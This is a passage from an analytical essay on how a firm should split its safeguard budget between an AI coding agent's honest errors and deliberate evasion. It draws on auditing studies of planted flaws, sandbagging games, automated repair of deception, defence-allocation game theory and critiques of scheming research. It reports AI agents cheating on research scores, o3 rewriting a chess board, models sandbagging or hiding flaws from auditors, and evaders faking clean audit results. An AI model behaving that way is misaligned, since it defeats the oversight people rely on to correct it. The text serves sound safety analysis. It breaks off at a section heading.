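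The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which often brought out material that direct questions did not. Tools that examine the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly worse on the versions with the stronger training against confession.

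| Audit | Planted flaws found | Healthy models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game (2025) | 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% of runs | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | None included |

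The AuditBench percentages are rough stand-ins for sensitivity. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, but requiring the particular behaviour to be named makes it harder than noticing that something is wrong. Every model had a planted flaw, so again there is no false-positive rate. If the firm assumed a false-positive rate of 10%, a test with a sensitivity of 58.0% would be worth 6.1 in the illustration, and one with a sensitivity of 35.5% would be worth 2.1. Most of the 14 behaviours are also very different from sabotage, although all the models were trained not to confess and resemble an evader in that respect.

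The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The easiest group of models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The investigator succeeded on these 51.3% of the time, averaged over the tools. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and the success rate fell to 22.2%. With the same assumed false-positive rate, the test's value is 4.7 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. A firm that calibrated its test on the first group and then met a flaw like those in the second would overvalue the test nearly eightfold.

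Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although his own strong bet was on five to ten years. The AuditBench results suggest that the longer estimate is safer. But part of the difficulty was the investigator. On the models that faked programming solutions, one interpretability tool found patterns related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools.

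### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these figures come from flaws that were planted deliberately, which may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) illustrates the problem with 33 model organisms built on seven base models. Researchers feed the same ordinary text to a model before and after its special training, and subtract one set of internal numbers from the other. The difference tends to point to the subject of the training, even though the text is unrelated to it. A natural flaw might leave no such trace, because it would have developed along with everything else the model learned, and the firm might have no earlier version without the flaw to use for comparison.

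Sheshadri and colleagues concede that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. In the illustration, if a test catches 80% of planted evaders but the firm thinks it would catch only 50% of natural ones, the test's value to the firm falls from 12.4 to 4.5.

Defenders of model organisms can answer that the objection makes bad results more useful. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that misses three-quarters of the planted flaws will probably miss an even larger share of the natural ones, and the firm can drop it. On this view, trials on model organisms are better for ruling tools out than for certifying them, but they still save money.

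Planted flaws may not always be easy to find, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training often damages a model in ways that make its flaw harder to find. One published set of organisms had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car through training in which they answered only yes or no. A model trained this way could not give an auditor any reasons for its decisions. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these organisms by a gentler method. The ones that regained most of their general ability were also the ones whose hidden rule became easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words.

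In a second collection, of 19 organisms, success with the logit lens rose with the organism's score on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so flaws were easier to find with this tool in organisms that more closely resembled ordinary models. The models were very small by current standards, and in the first collection the researchers highlight this link for only one of the nine tools they tried, so the finding may not carry over to the firm's agent. But it undermines the assumption that realism always makes a flaw harder to detect. Wang and colleagues also found recipes that left obvious traces, as the objection predicts.

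The sandbagging game may also overstate or understate how hard real sandbaggers are to catch. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned to underperform without reasoning about it in words, so auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that came to sandbag without being deliberately trained to might be easier to catch if it planned in writing, or harder if it adapted to the auditors.

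To account for this objection, a firm can calibrate each test on flaws planted in many different ways and treat the spread of results as its uncertainty, since subtracting a fixed amount from every published hit rate would not correct for it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend something similar because nobody knows which training method best imitates the flaws of future models. UK AISI also wants methods tested on as diverse a set of model organisms as possible, and says researchers have yet to build robustly misaligned models that probes cannot easily detect. Redwood's weak schemers might eventually help fill this gap if researchers can check them against the few natural cases that turn up.

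### Whether developers can repair what they find

Much of the case for diagnosis depends on what a developer can do after finding that a model is misaligned. The gain already calculated is for a developer that can only move money towards isolation. Diagnosis is worth more if the developer can also remove the misalignment.

The most extensive evidence on repair comes from an August 2026 report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults, including deception, score-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and for each picked a small open model that clearly had it. Teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each trial took about half an hour on a single chip. The agents could see their scores on three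 to five benchmarks for the fault, but not the test questions. The researchers also kept another benchmark secret from the agents.

The repairs worked on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the report. The best-scoring methods also improved results on the hidden benchmark for every fault, and the repairs chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

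In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its version reached an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This test is the closest to a real developer's position, but its result is less independent than the others because the score came from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was optimising. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports similar success with another automated system on faults such as sycophancy and political bias. Both studies came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if its models could do this work.

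The repairs may have had side effects. The repaired models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly ten points or more in half of them. Chen and colleagues note that their check on general ability could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out only larger drops. They also did not test whether a repair survives further training on other tasks.

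Some agents also cheated. Monitoring found 39 attempts among 1,601 proposed methods, mostly re-runs of the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but none of the reported results came from cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a subtler problem: the errors left in automated research will tend to be the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reply that an objective benchmark decides whether a repair works in their study, so the result does not depend on a reviewer's judgement. This is a fair answer for faults that benchmarks measure well, but a weaker one for deliberate evasion, because a model that recognised the benchmark could score well on it without changing how it behaves in real use.

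None of the ten faults is evasion in the sense that matters most to the firm. The closest evidence comes from the sandbagging game, where detection went badly. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, including the one the auditors never conclusively identified. Taylor and colleagues caution that deliberately created sandbaggers may be easier to fix than ones that arise naturally. OpenAI and Apollo also describe an early training method that reduces scheming, but a model that schemes less often still sometimes evades.

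This success weakens the case for diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers simply apply the training to remove any possible sandbagging, since removing it is easier than detecting it. A developer who would train every model this way doesn't need to know which ones are sandbagging.

A repair strengthens the case for finding out first only when it depends on the diagnosis, as the illustration shows. In the version where an evader also makes honest errors, certainty about the agent's type is worth 26.0 without a repair. The firm then gains access to a repair that uses one unit of the budget and works on four evaders in five. If the firm needs a diagnosis to know what to train against, certainty is worth 32.8. If it can apply the same repair without a diagnosis, it will do so, and certainty is worth only 11.4.

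The evidence is mixed on whether fixing a fault requires identifying it first. The automated researchers needed a benchmark for each fault, so somebody had to identify the fault beforehand. But when Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, it used a general treatment for all ten faults at once.

Giving every model the same treatment is sensible only if it does no harm to models that have a different fault or none. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests whether training a model to be consistent suppresses or amplifies its faults, using model organisms with four kinds of planted fault. The training may leave an already misaligned model more firmly misaligned. Chen and colleagues cite this danger as their reason for treating the ten faults together and rejecting any repair that made one of them significantly worse. Their check covers only those ten faults, so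 a firm whose agent had an eleventh would not know if the treatment had made it worse.

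## The case for preparing for deliberate evasion without waiting to know

Some people would have the firm assume that its agent adapts to checks and adopt evasion-resistant safeguards at once, because an evader could do far more harm than a careless agent and might pass any test the firm gave it. A developer takes a similar approach when it trains every model against sandbagging without first finding out which ones sandbag. If detecting misalignment matters little in practice, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has argued it may, the firm has less reason to wait.

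The fullest version of this argument comes from work on defence budgets. After the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government had to divide limited money between protection against terrorists, who study defences and plan around them, and protection against natural disasters, which strike whatever the defences are. Researchers who model such problems call an attacker strategic if it responds to the defences and non-strategic if it does not. An AI agent that deliberately evades safeguards differs from one that makes honest errors in the same way, because it responds to the safeguards.

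### Chance and adversaries

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that the two kinds of threat call for opposite plans. The best plan against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best plan against an adversary spreads money to lower the damage he could do at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

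Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, set out the mechanism in a similar model, where each unit of money removes a fixed amount of damage from a site until none is left. Suppose, with invented figures, that three sites would lose 10, 8 and 4 if struck, and that a storm will hit one of them, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The defender has six units of money, and each removes one unit of damage. A unit reduces the expected loss most at the third site, because the storm is most likely to strike there. The defender therefore spends four units to protect that site completely and the other two on the second site, which leaves an expected loss of 3.8.

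An adversary would see the plan for the storm and strike the first site, where he could still do damage of 10. To limit him to 6, the defender should put four units into the first site and two into the second. The third site needs nothing, because he could never do more than 4 there. This plan has an expected loss of 5.0 against the storm. Compared with the plan for the storm, it raises the expected loss by 1.2 if the threat turns out to be chance and reduces the loss by 4 if it turns out to be an adversary. The margins would differ with other figures, but the plan for an adversary always has the lower worst case, because it is chosen to minimise the worst case.

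The same contrast appears when a site has several layers of protection. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (January 2025), which illustrates its models with data on school shootings, recommends favouring the outer layers against threats that strike by chance. Against a strategic attacker, it recommends splitting resources within each layer so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another.

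### Why an ordinary risk estimate can mislead

If the firm tries to handle an evader by estimating where it would put its faults and guarding those places, the plan can fail for a reason that Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Probabilistic risk assessment grew up around engineered systems such as nuclear reactors, which don't change their behavior in response to the assessment. Applied to terrorism, it multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that the attack succeeds and by the damage it would do. But an attacker who learns of the assessment can respond to it. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, he might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He would then choose the attack in the middle, and the experts' ranking would be wrong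 because he had responded to it.

Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may know things that the defender does not. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so a defender following an ordinary assessment would defend only against B, saving an expected 540,000 lives.

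Now suppose the attacker can find out whether B would work before he commits. There is a 60% chance he finds that it would, and otherwise he switches to A. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives. Defending lightly against both saves 480,000 in the cases where he uses B and 96,000 in those where he switches to A and succeeds, for a total of 576,000. If the attacker's research could not change his mind, the light defence would save only 480,000, and the ordinary recommendation to defend only against B would be right. The defender's best plan therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may have no way of knowing.

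A coding agent may be in the attacker's position, since it often knows the code it is changing better than the reviewers do. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means considering every probability the evidence allows and choosing the plan whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the running illustration, a firm that thought the chance of an evader was between 1% and 20% would plan for 20% and put 6.5 of its ten units into evasion-resistant safeguards. A firm that would not commit to any range would put in 8.8 and expect a loss of 70.6 whichever type of model it had. If the chance was really 10%, the second firm's expected loss would be well above the 42.3 expected from the best split.

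An adversary can also change how hard he tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, show that more defence may lead an attacker to reduce his effort, because attacking has become less profitable, or to increase it, to make up for the lower chance of success. In one of their examples, the chance of damage is a/(10(a + d + 1)), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending. Each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. If he values the damage at 500, he puts in about 6.1 units of effort against a target with no added defence and succeeds 8.6% of the time. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker raises his effort to 12.5 and succeeds 5.0% of the time. A defender who assumed that the attacker's effort would stay the same would expect 3.3%. The attacker gives up only when the defender's spending reaches 49.

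Nobody knows whether an agent trying to evade safeguards would respond to tighter ones in this way. But a firm that tested its safeguards on an agent that wasn't trying to evade them would overestimate how well they work, for the same reason.

Zhuang and Bier's broader conclusion gives less support to preparing for an adversary. As the number of targets grows, hardening each one against attack becomes less worthwhile, because the attacker can move to one that is less well defended. Natural disasters don't respond to defenses in this way, so protecting against them becomes relatively more attractive, and Zhuang and Bier suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to put so much emphasis on terrorism. They exempt what they call overarching measures, such as intelligence and border security, which protect every target at once. A large program has thousands of places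 where a fault could do harm, so by this reasoning the firm should spend its money for resisting evasion on measures that cover the whole program, such as isolation, rather than on guarding each place against an evader.

### An attacker of unknown type and 47 cities

None of this covers how to act when the defender does not know which kind of threat it faces. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) puts both kinds into one model. A government divides $675 million, the total of federal urban security grants for fiscal year 2004, among 47 US urban areas. An attacker then strikes one of them. With probability q he is strategic, meaning he observes the defences and attacks wherever the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise he is non-strategic and chooses his target with fixed probabilities that the government knows.

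An attack on a city that stands to lose v has an expected loss of v·exp(−0.01c) once the government has spent c million dollars on defending it. This is the same kind of curve as in the firm's illustration. The government wants to minimise

q × (the largest remaining loss in any city) + (1 − q) × (the average remaining loss in the cities that a non-strategic attacker would hit)

In one of their cases, the non-strategic attacker hits New York or Chicago with equal probability, and q is 0.5. The table gives the expected property loss from an attack on each city, in millions of dollars, under three plans with the same budget. The first plan is the best hedge, the second assumes the attacker is certainly strategic, and the third assumes he is certainly not.

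| | No defence | Best hedge | Assume strategic | Assume non-strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 413 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 7.5 |
| Chicago | 115 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 7.5 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 24.5 | 20.9 | 57.0 |
| Washington, D.C. | 36 | 24.5 | 20.9 | 36.0 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 24.5 | 20.9 | 34.0 |
| Philadelphia | 21 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| **Expected loss at q = 0.5** | | **20.45** | **20.89** | **32.3** |

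A government that assumes a strategic attacker spreads its defences so that an attack on any of six cities would cause the same loss, and it loses 20.89 whichever type he is. One that assumes a non-strategic attacker defends only New York and Chicago. It loses 7.53 if it is right, but if it is wrong the attacker goes to undefended San Francisco and it loses 57. If the two types are equally likely, its average loss is about 32.3. Shan and Zhuang do not report this average, but it follows from their results. Compared with the best possible hedge, the government loses 0.44 more by assuming a strategic attacker and almost 12 more by assuming a non-strategic one.

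If q is the chance that the attacker is strategic, the two assumptions lead to equal expected losses when 20.89 = 57q + 7.53(1 − q), or when q is 27%. Assuming a strategic attacker is therefore better until the chance of a non-strategic one passes 73%. Shan and Zhuang repeated the calculation with more effective defences and with non-strategic attackers who strike one, two, five or all 47 cities, and 73% was the lowest threshold they found at this budget. When they varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge that it could fall below 50% in extreme cases. They conclude that a government that does not know how an attacker will behave is safer assuming that he is strategic.

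Preparing for a strategic attacker does not mean giving every target some protection, because a thin spread achieves little against someone who can choose where to attack. The actual grants in 2004 went to all 47 areas. New York received $47 million, or 7% of the money, although it accounted for more than half of the expected property losses. Fresno received $7.1 million, although its expected loss was $0.2 million. With the effectiveness of 0.01 assumed in this case, a strategic attacker could still have inflicted an expected loss of about 258 on New York under that division. This figure does not estimate New York's real exposure, because the effectiveness is an assumption and the city had other protection besides the grants.

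These results support the firm's choice less than they first appear to. In the illustration, the firm puts the chance that its agent is an evader at 10%, so the chance that it isn't is 90%, well above the 73% threshold. In the 47-city case with a q of 10%, the loss from assuming a strategic attacker is still 20.9, compared with 12.5 from assuming a non-strategic one. If defences were five times as effective, the threshold would be at least 93%, and the safe default would again be better. Anyone who cites this literature to support the firm's choice therefore needs to say how likely they think evasion is and how well their safeguards work, because the conclusion depends on both.

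### What the government would still pay to know

Finding out the attacker's type can still be valuable even when a plan does almost as well as the best hedge. Shan and Zhuang do not calculate the value of that information, but it can be calculated from the same figures. If the government learned the type before dividing its budget, it would lose 20.89 half the time and 7.53 the other half, an average of about 14.2. The best hedge loses 20.45, so the EVPI is about 6.2, or 30% of the expected loss.

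Most of this value comes from learning that the attacker is not strategic, which lets the government improve on its hedge by 8.8, compared with 3.7 if it learns that he is. A government that had adopted the safe default would gain only from learning that he is not strategic, since otherwise it would keep its current plan. It could then move money from the other four cities to New York and Chicago and cut its loss from 20.89 to 7.53. Information is worth about 6.7 to this government, slightly more than to one that hedges as well as possible.

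The case also shows the difference between knowing the attacker's type and having a good estimate of its probability, q. A government that used the exact q of 0.5 did only 2% better than one that ignored q and assumed the worst, so arguing about whether q was 40% or 60% would have been a poor use of its time. It would have been worth finding out which type of attacker it faced, if there had been any way to do so.

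### How overlap changes the firm's calculation

The safe default gives up little protection in the 47 cities because a dollar spent in Chicago protects Chicago from either type of attacker. A government that assumes a strategic attacker still puts $469 million of its $675 million into the two cities that a non-strategic one would hit. In the extreme case where a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike any of the 47 cities, Shan and Zhuang find that the best division of the money is the same for both types, so knowing the type would be worth nothing.

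The firm's illustration has so far assumed the opposite extreme, that evasion-resistant spending does nothing about honest errors. Let k be the overlap, from 0 to 1. The loss from honest errors becomes 100·exp(−0.3(x + ky)), and the loss from an evader is still 1000·exp(−0.3y). The results below, again illustrative, assume a 10% chance of an evader and a budget of ten units.

| Overlap | Best evasion-resistant spending | Expected loss, best split | Expected loss, all evasion-resistant | EVPI |
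|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 42.3 | 95.0 | 32.9 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 33.6 | 47.5 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

Assuming the worst, which means spending everything on evasion-resistant safeguards, is a bad plan when there is no overlap. The firm's expected loss would be 95, more than twice that of the best split and not much better than the 104.5 it would expect if it assumed honest errors and spent everything on safeguards against those. With an overlap of 0.5, the expected loss from assuming the worst is 25.1, only 1.2 more than with the best split, while the expected loss from assuming honest errors is still 104.5. Above an overlap of about 0.63, assuming the worst is the best plan.

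Overlap also lowers the probability of an evader at which preparing for evasion makes sense. If the firm had to spend its whole budget on one kind of safeguard, it would do better to choose the evasion-resistant kind whenever that probability was above 9% with no overlap, or above 1.8% with an overlap of 0.5. A sceptic who puts the probability at 3% might therefore agree to prepare for an evader after considering how the same measures would help with ordinary mistakes.

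The value of finding out whether the agent is an evader falls as overlap rises, from 32.9 with no overlap to 14.4 at 0.5 and zero at 1. With no overlap, roughly half of this value comes from learning that the agent is an evader. At 0.5, nearly four-fifths comes from learning that it is not, because the firm is already well prepared for an evader and can move money back to catching errors. The firm's imperfect test, which flags 80% of evaders and 10% of other agents, is worth 12.4 with no overlap and 4.9 at 0.5, and clean results account for 2.9 of that 4.9.

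This makes the reliability of a clean result more important to a firm that starts from the safe default, since it tests mainly to find out whether it can relax its safeguards. But a model that was deliberately evading detection would also try to produce a clean result.

### Which safeguards overlap

Nobody seems to have measured the overlap of real safeguards for AI agents, so the firm has to estimate it from where each kind of fault causes damage. For damage that the agent does directly to the firm's own systems, such as wiping a database, the overlap may be close to 1, because isolation and narrow permissions prevent such damage whatever its cause, and backups that the agent cannot reach let the firm recover from it.

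The overlap is much smaller for flaws in the product, such as the insecure login page. Software that detects hidden messages between agents would catch hardly any ordinary bugs. Reading every change in full is the safeguard most likely to help against both deliberate evasion and ordinary bugs, and a firm that could not afford to do this for the whole program might still afford it for the most sensitive code.

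Whether a measure that works against both threats is worth buying depends on its price. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, compare joint protection against terrorism and natural disasters with separate protection against each. When joint protection is cheap enough, the defender relies on it alone. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever separate kind is more cost-effective. Once a unit of joint protection costs more than one unit of each separate kind combined, the defender stops buying it. If two separate safeguards cost the same, a firm that wanted both kinds of protection would therefore pay for a full reading at 1.8 times the cost of one safeguard, but not at 2.2 times.

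A single figure for overlap also averages over safeguards that work against very different faults. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) models a defender with several types of resource, each of which may be effective against several types of attack, facing an attacker who has a specialised resource for each type. A firm could borrow the idea by listing its safeguards and the faults it worries about, then marking which faults each safeguard would stop. Any fault left unmarked would be one that none of the firm's safeguards would stop.

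On this reasoning, the case for preparing without waiting is strong for a firm whose agent mostly operates systems, for instance by moving data or managing servers. It is weaker for one whose agent mostly writes code for customers, because isolation and permissions do not reduce the most common faults in that code. If the overlap is zero and there is a nine in ten chance that the agent is merely careless, a firm that assumes deliberate evasion will probably suffer the full loss of 100 from honest errors, because it has nothing in place to catch them.

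### What the safe default costs

Evasion-resistant measures slow useful work, which is a serious objection that overlap does not address. An agent without internet access cannot look up documentation, and one with narrow permissions has to stop and ask. The firm bears these delays every day, whether or not the agent is an evader.

Even a small delay can make information valuable again. In the most favourable case for the safe default, an overlap of 1, the EVPI was zero. Now suppose that each unit of evasion-resistant spending also causes delays that add 1 unit of loss. The firm should still spend all ten units on evasion-resistant safeguards, because the protection prevents more loss than the delays add. But if it knew that its agent made only honest errors, it could catch them equally well with ordinary safeguards and avoid the 10 units of loss from delays. It has a 90% chance of learning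 this, so certainty is worth 9.0 units. A firm that prepares first should record the losses its restrictions cause, so that it can work out how much a trustworthy clean result would be worth.

Preparing first can also leave resources in the wrong place when more arrive. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum prove that a defender with one kind of resource never has to undo earlier decisions as its budget grows, but a defender with two kinds may have to. In their example, two sites would lose 2 and 1 if undefended. The defender puts its one unit of the first resource at the first site, which leaves both sites exposed to a loss of 1. Two units of a second resource then arrive, and these work much better at the first site than at the second. The defender does best to use them at the first site and move the original unit to the second, which reduces the exposure of both sites to 0.4. If the original unit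 cannot move, the worst exposure is 0.68.

A firm that prepares for evasion now and expects a larger budget later should start with measures it can move or drop. For example, it can easily loosen permissions but would find it hard to put a specially built facility to another use.

### Where the comparison with cities fails

Shan and Zhuang assume that a strategic attacker sees all the defences and values each city exactly as the government does, so he always attacks where the government would lose most. An evader might not know which safeguards the firm has in place, and its aims might overlap only slightly with what the firm fears most. Both differences would make it less dangerous than the attacker in the model, so preparing for that attacker would be more cautious than the calculation suggests. But the evader could also be more dangerous, because it may understand the code better than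 the firm does, whereas the government in the model knows everything about its cities except who is going to attack them.

A government also can't run an attacker through many trial attacks to see how he behaves, or retrain him if it dislikes the result. The firm can do both with its agent, though imperfectly, so it has more ways to use information than the government had. The EVPI in the 47 cities is therefore a poor guide to how much the firm should spend on diagnosis.

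The evidence for a strategic opponent is also stronger for terrorism. Zhuang and Bier open their paper with the 9/11 Commission's finding that terrorists analyse defences and plan accordingly, so a government that sets q at 0.5 is not being alarmist. The firm has no comparable finding about its own agent, so a much lower q might be reasonable.

Finally, Shan and Zhuang give both types of attacker the same total probability of attacking. But a careless coding agent makes mistakes all the time, while an evader might act once a year or never. The firm has to reflect this difference in its loss figures, so the 100 for honest errors should cover all losses from those errors over the whole period. If that figure were 200, the best evasion-resistant spending with no overlap would fall from about 5.2 units to 4.0.

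## The case for spending mainly on honest errors

The firm finds honest errors in its agent's work every week but has no such record of deliberate evasion. Some people would base the budget on this difference, and the illustration's invented numbers support them if evasion is unlikely enough. If the chance of an evader is 1%, a firm that ignores evasion and spends everything on catching errors has an expected loss of 14.9, only slightly more than the 14.0 for the best split. If it spent everything on evasion-resistant measures, its expected loss would be 99.5.

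At a probability of 10%, just above the break-even of one in eleven, a firm that ignores evasion has more than twice the expected loss it would have with the best split of spending. Spending mainly on honest errors is therefore justified only if there is evidence that evasion is rare as well as that errors are common.

### Failures that involve no scheming

In a 2025 essay on using AI to automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes failures caused by scheming from those that would happen without it. He begins by assuming the model is capable and has no secret agenda, and still finds several ways its work could go wrong.

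Two causes of poor work concern evaluation. In reward hacking, the model cheats in a way that earns a good evaluation, such as bypassing the tests on its code. In what Carlsmith calls cluelessness, the people judging the work can't tell what to think of it. A model may also do poor work because there were too few good examples to train it on, or because nobody put in the effort to make it good at that task.

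Cluelessness is probably the hardest of these for the firm to budget for. Suppose the agent proposes a new design for the customer database and gives sensible reasons. The design works today and passes every test, but nobody can say whether it will cause trouble in two years. If an engineer had proposed it, her manager could also consider how she works and whether she was trying to do a good job. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and he points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so more depends on judging the output. He expects output to be easiest to judge where success means raising a number, harder in ordinary empirical science, and hardest in conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it.

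He finds it somewhat reassuring that other fields have the same problems, since anyone who wants to automate valuable work has a reason to solve them. That helps alignment research less, because mistakes there may matter more and solutions may arrive too late. A firm that sells ordinary software has more reason to be reassured, since the rest of the industry is already paying to fix the problems it faces.

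Carlsmith calls scheming a very serious failure mode and does not conclude that developers should worry less about it. But his distinction shows that a firm could rule out evasion and still have most of its quality problems.

### How strong the evidence for scheming was

Much of the worry about evasion comes from experiments in which models appeared to deceive people or resist being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Such results caused excitement until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

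Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at UK AISI, argue that much of the research on scheming rests on anecdotes, that many studies lack a hypothesis or a control condition, that there is no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that researchers describe the results in language that assumes intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, claimed to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and operated the web browser for the model.

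Their point about controls is more damaging. Researchers have told models to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, then reported the models' wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless case, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown experiment has measured how models handle conflicting instructions. But they accept some of the findings, including that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program.

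If these criticisms are right, such studies should raise the firm's prior less than their authors would like. But discounting a study only returns the firm to what it believed before reading it, and Summerfield and colleagues say they do not consider scheming impossible or even unlikely in future models. To lower its prior to 1%, the firm would need positive evidence that models fail in some other way.

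### Measuring whether errors are consistent

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) offers evidence of that kind. The idea began with an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. He noticed that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume an AI that pursues one goal with great consistency. He suggested that more intelligent machines might instead be a hot mess of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour, which is how he describes humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet.

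To test this, the researchers gave the same model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

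The arithmetic is simplest for code. The researchers scored each attempt on each automatic test, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If an agent fails a given test in a fraction f of its attempts, its error on that test is f, the bias² is f², and the variance is f(1 − f). Incoherence is then 1 − f, as in these invented cases.

| Attempts that fail the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
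|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 3 in 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software), and safety questions, such as whether the model would want to survive. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model assigned to each answer, and two other versions gave similar results.

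The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a long argument may be able to reach more of a question's possible answers than a short one can.

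Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The most useful result for the firm may be about averaging several attempts. When the researchers combined o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias did not change. In the middle row of the table, averaging ten attempts would cut the error from 0.30 to about 0.11. If most of the agent's error comes from variance, repeated sampling is a good safeguard, at least for work that the agent can redo. The agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file, and Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for most actions in the world because they can't be undone.

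However, making a safeguard more effective can reduce the amount worth spending on it. Suppose that, in the illustration, repeated sampling makes spending on catching errors reduce losses at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.3. At a 10% chance of an evader, the firm's expected loss falls from 42.3 to 28.6, and the best amount to spend on catching errors falls from 4.8 units to 4.3. The firm needs less money to deal with honest errors, so it can spend more on resisting evasion.

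### What inconsistent errors reveal about evasion

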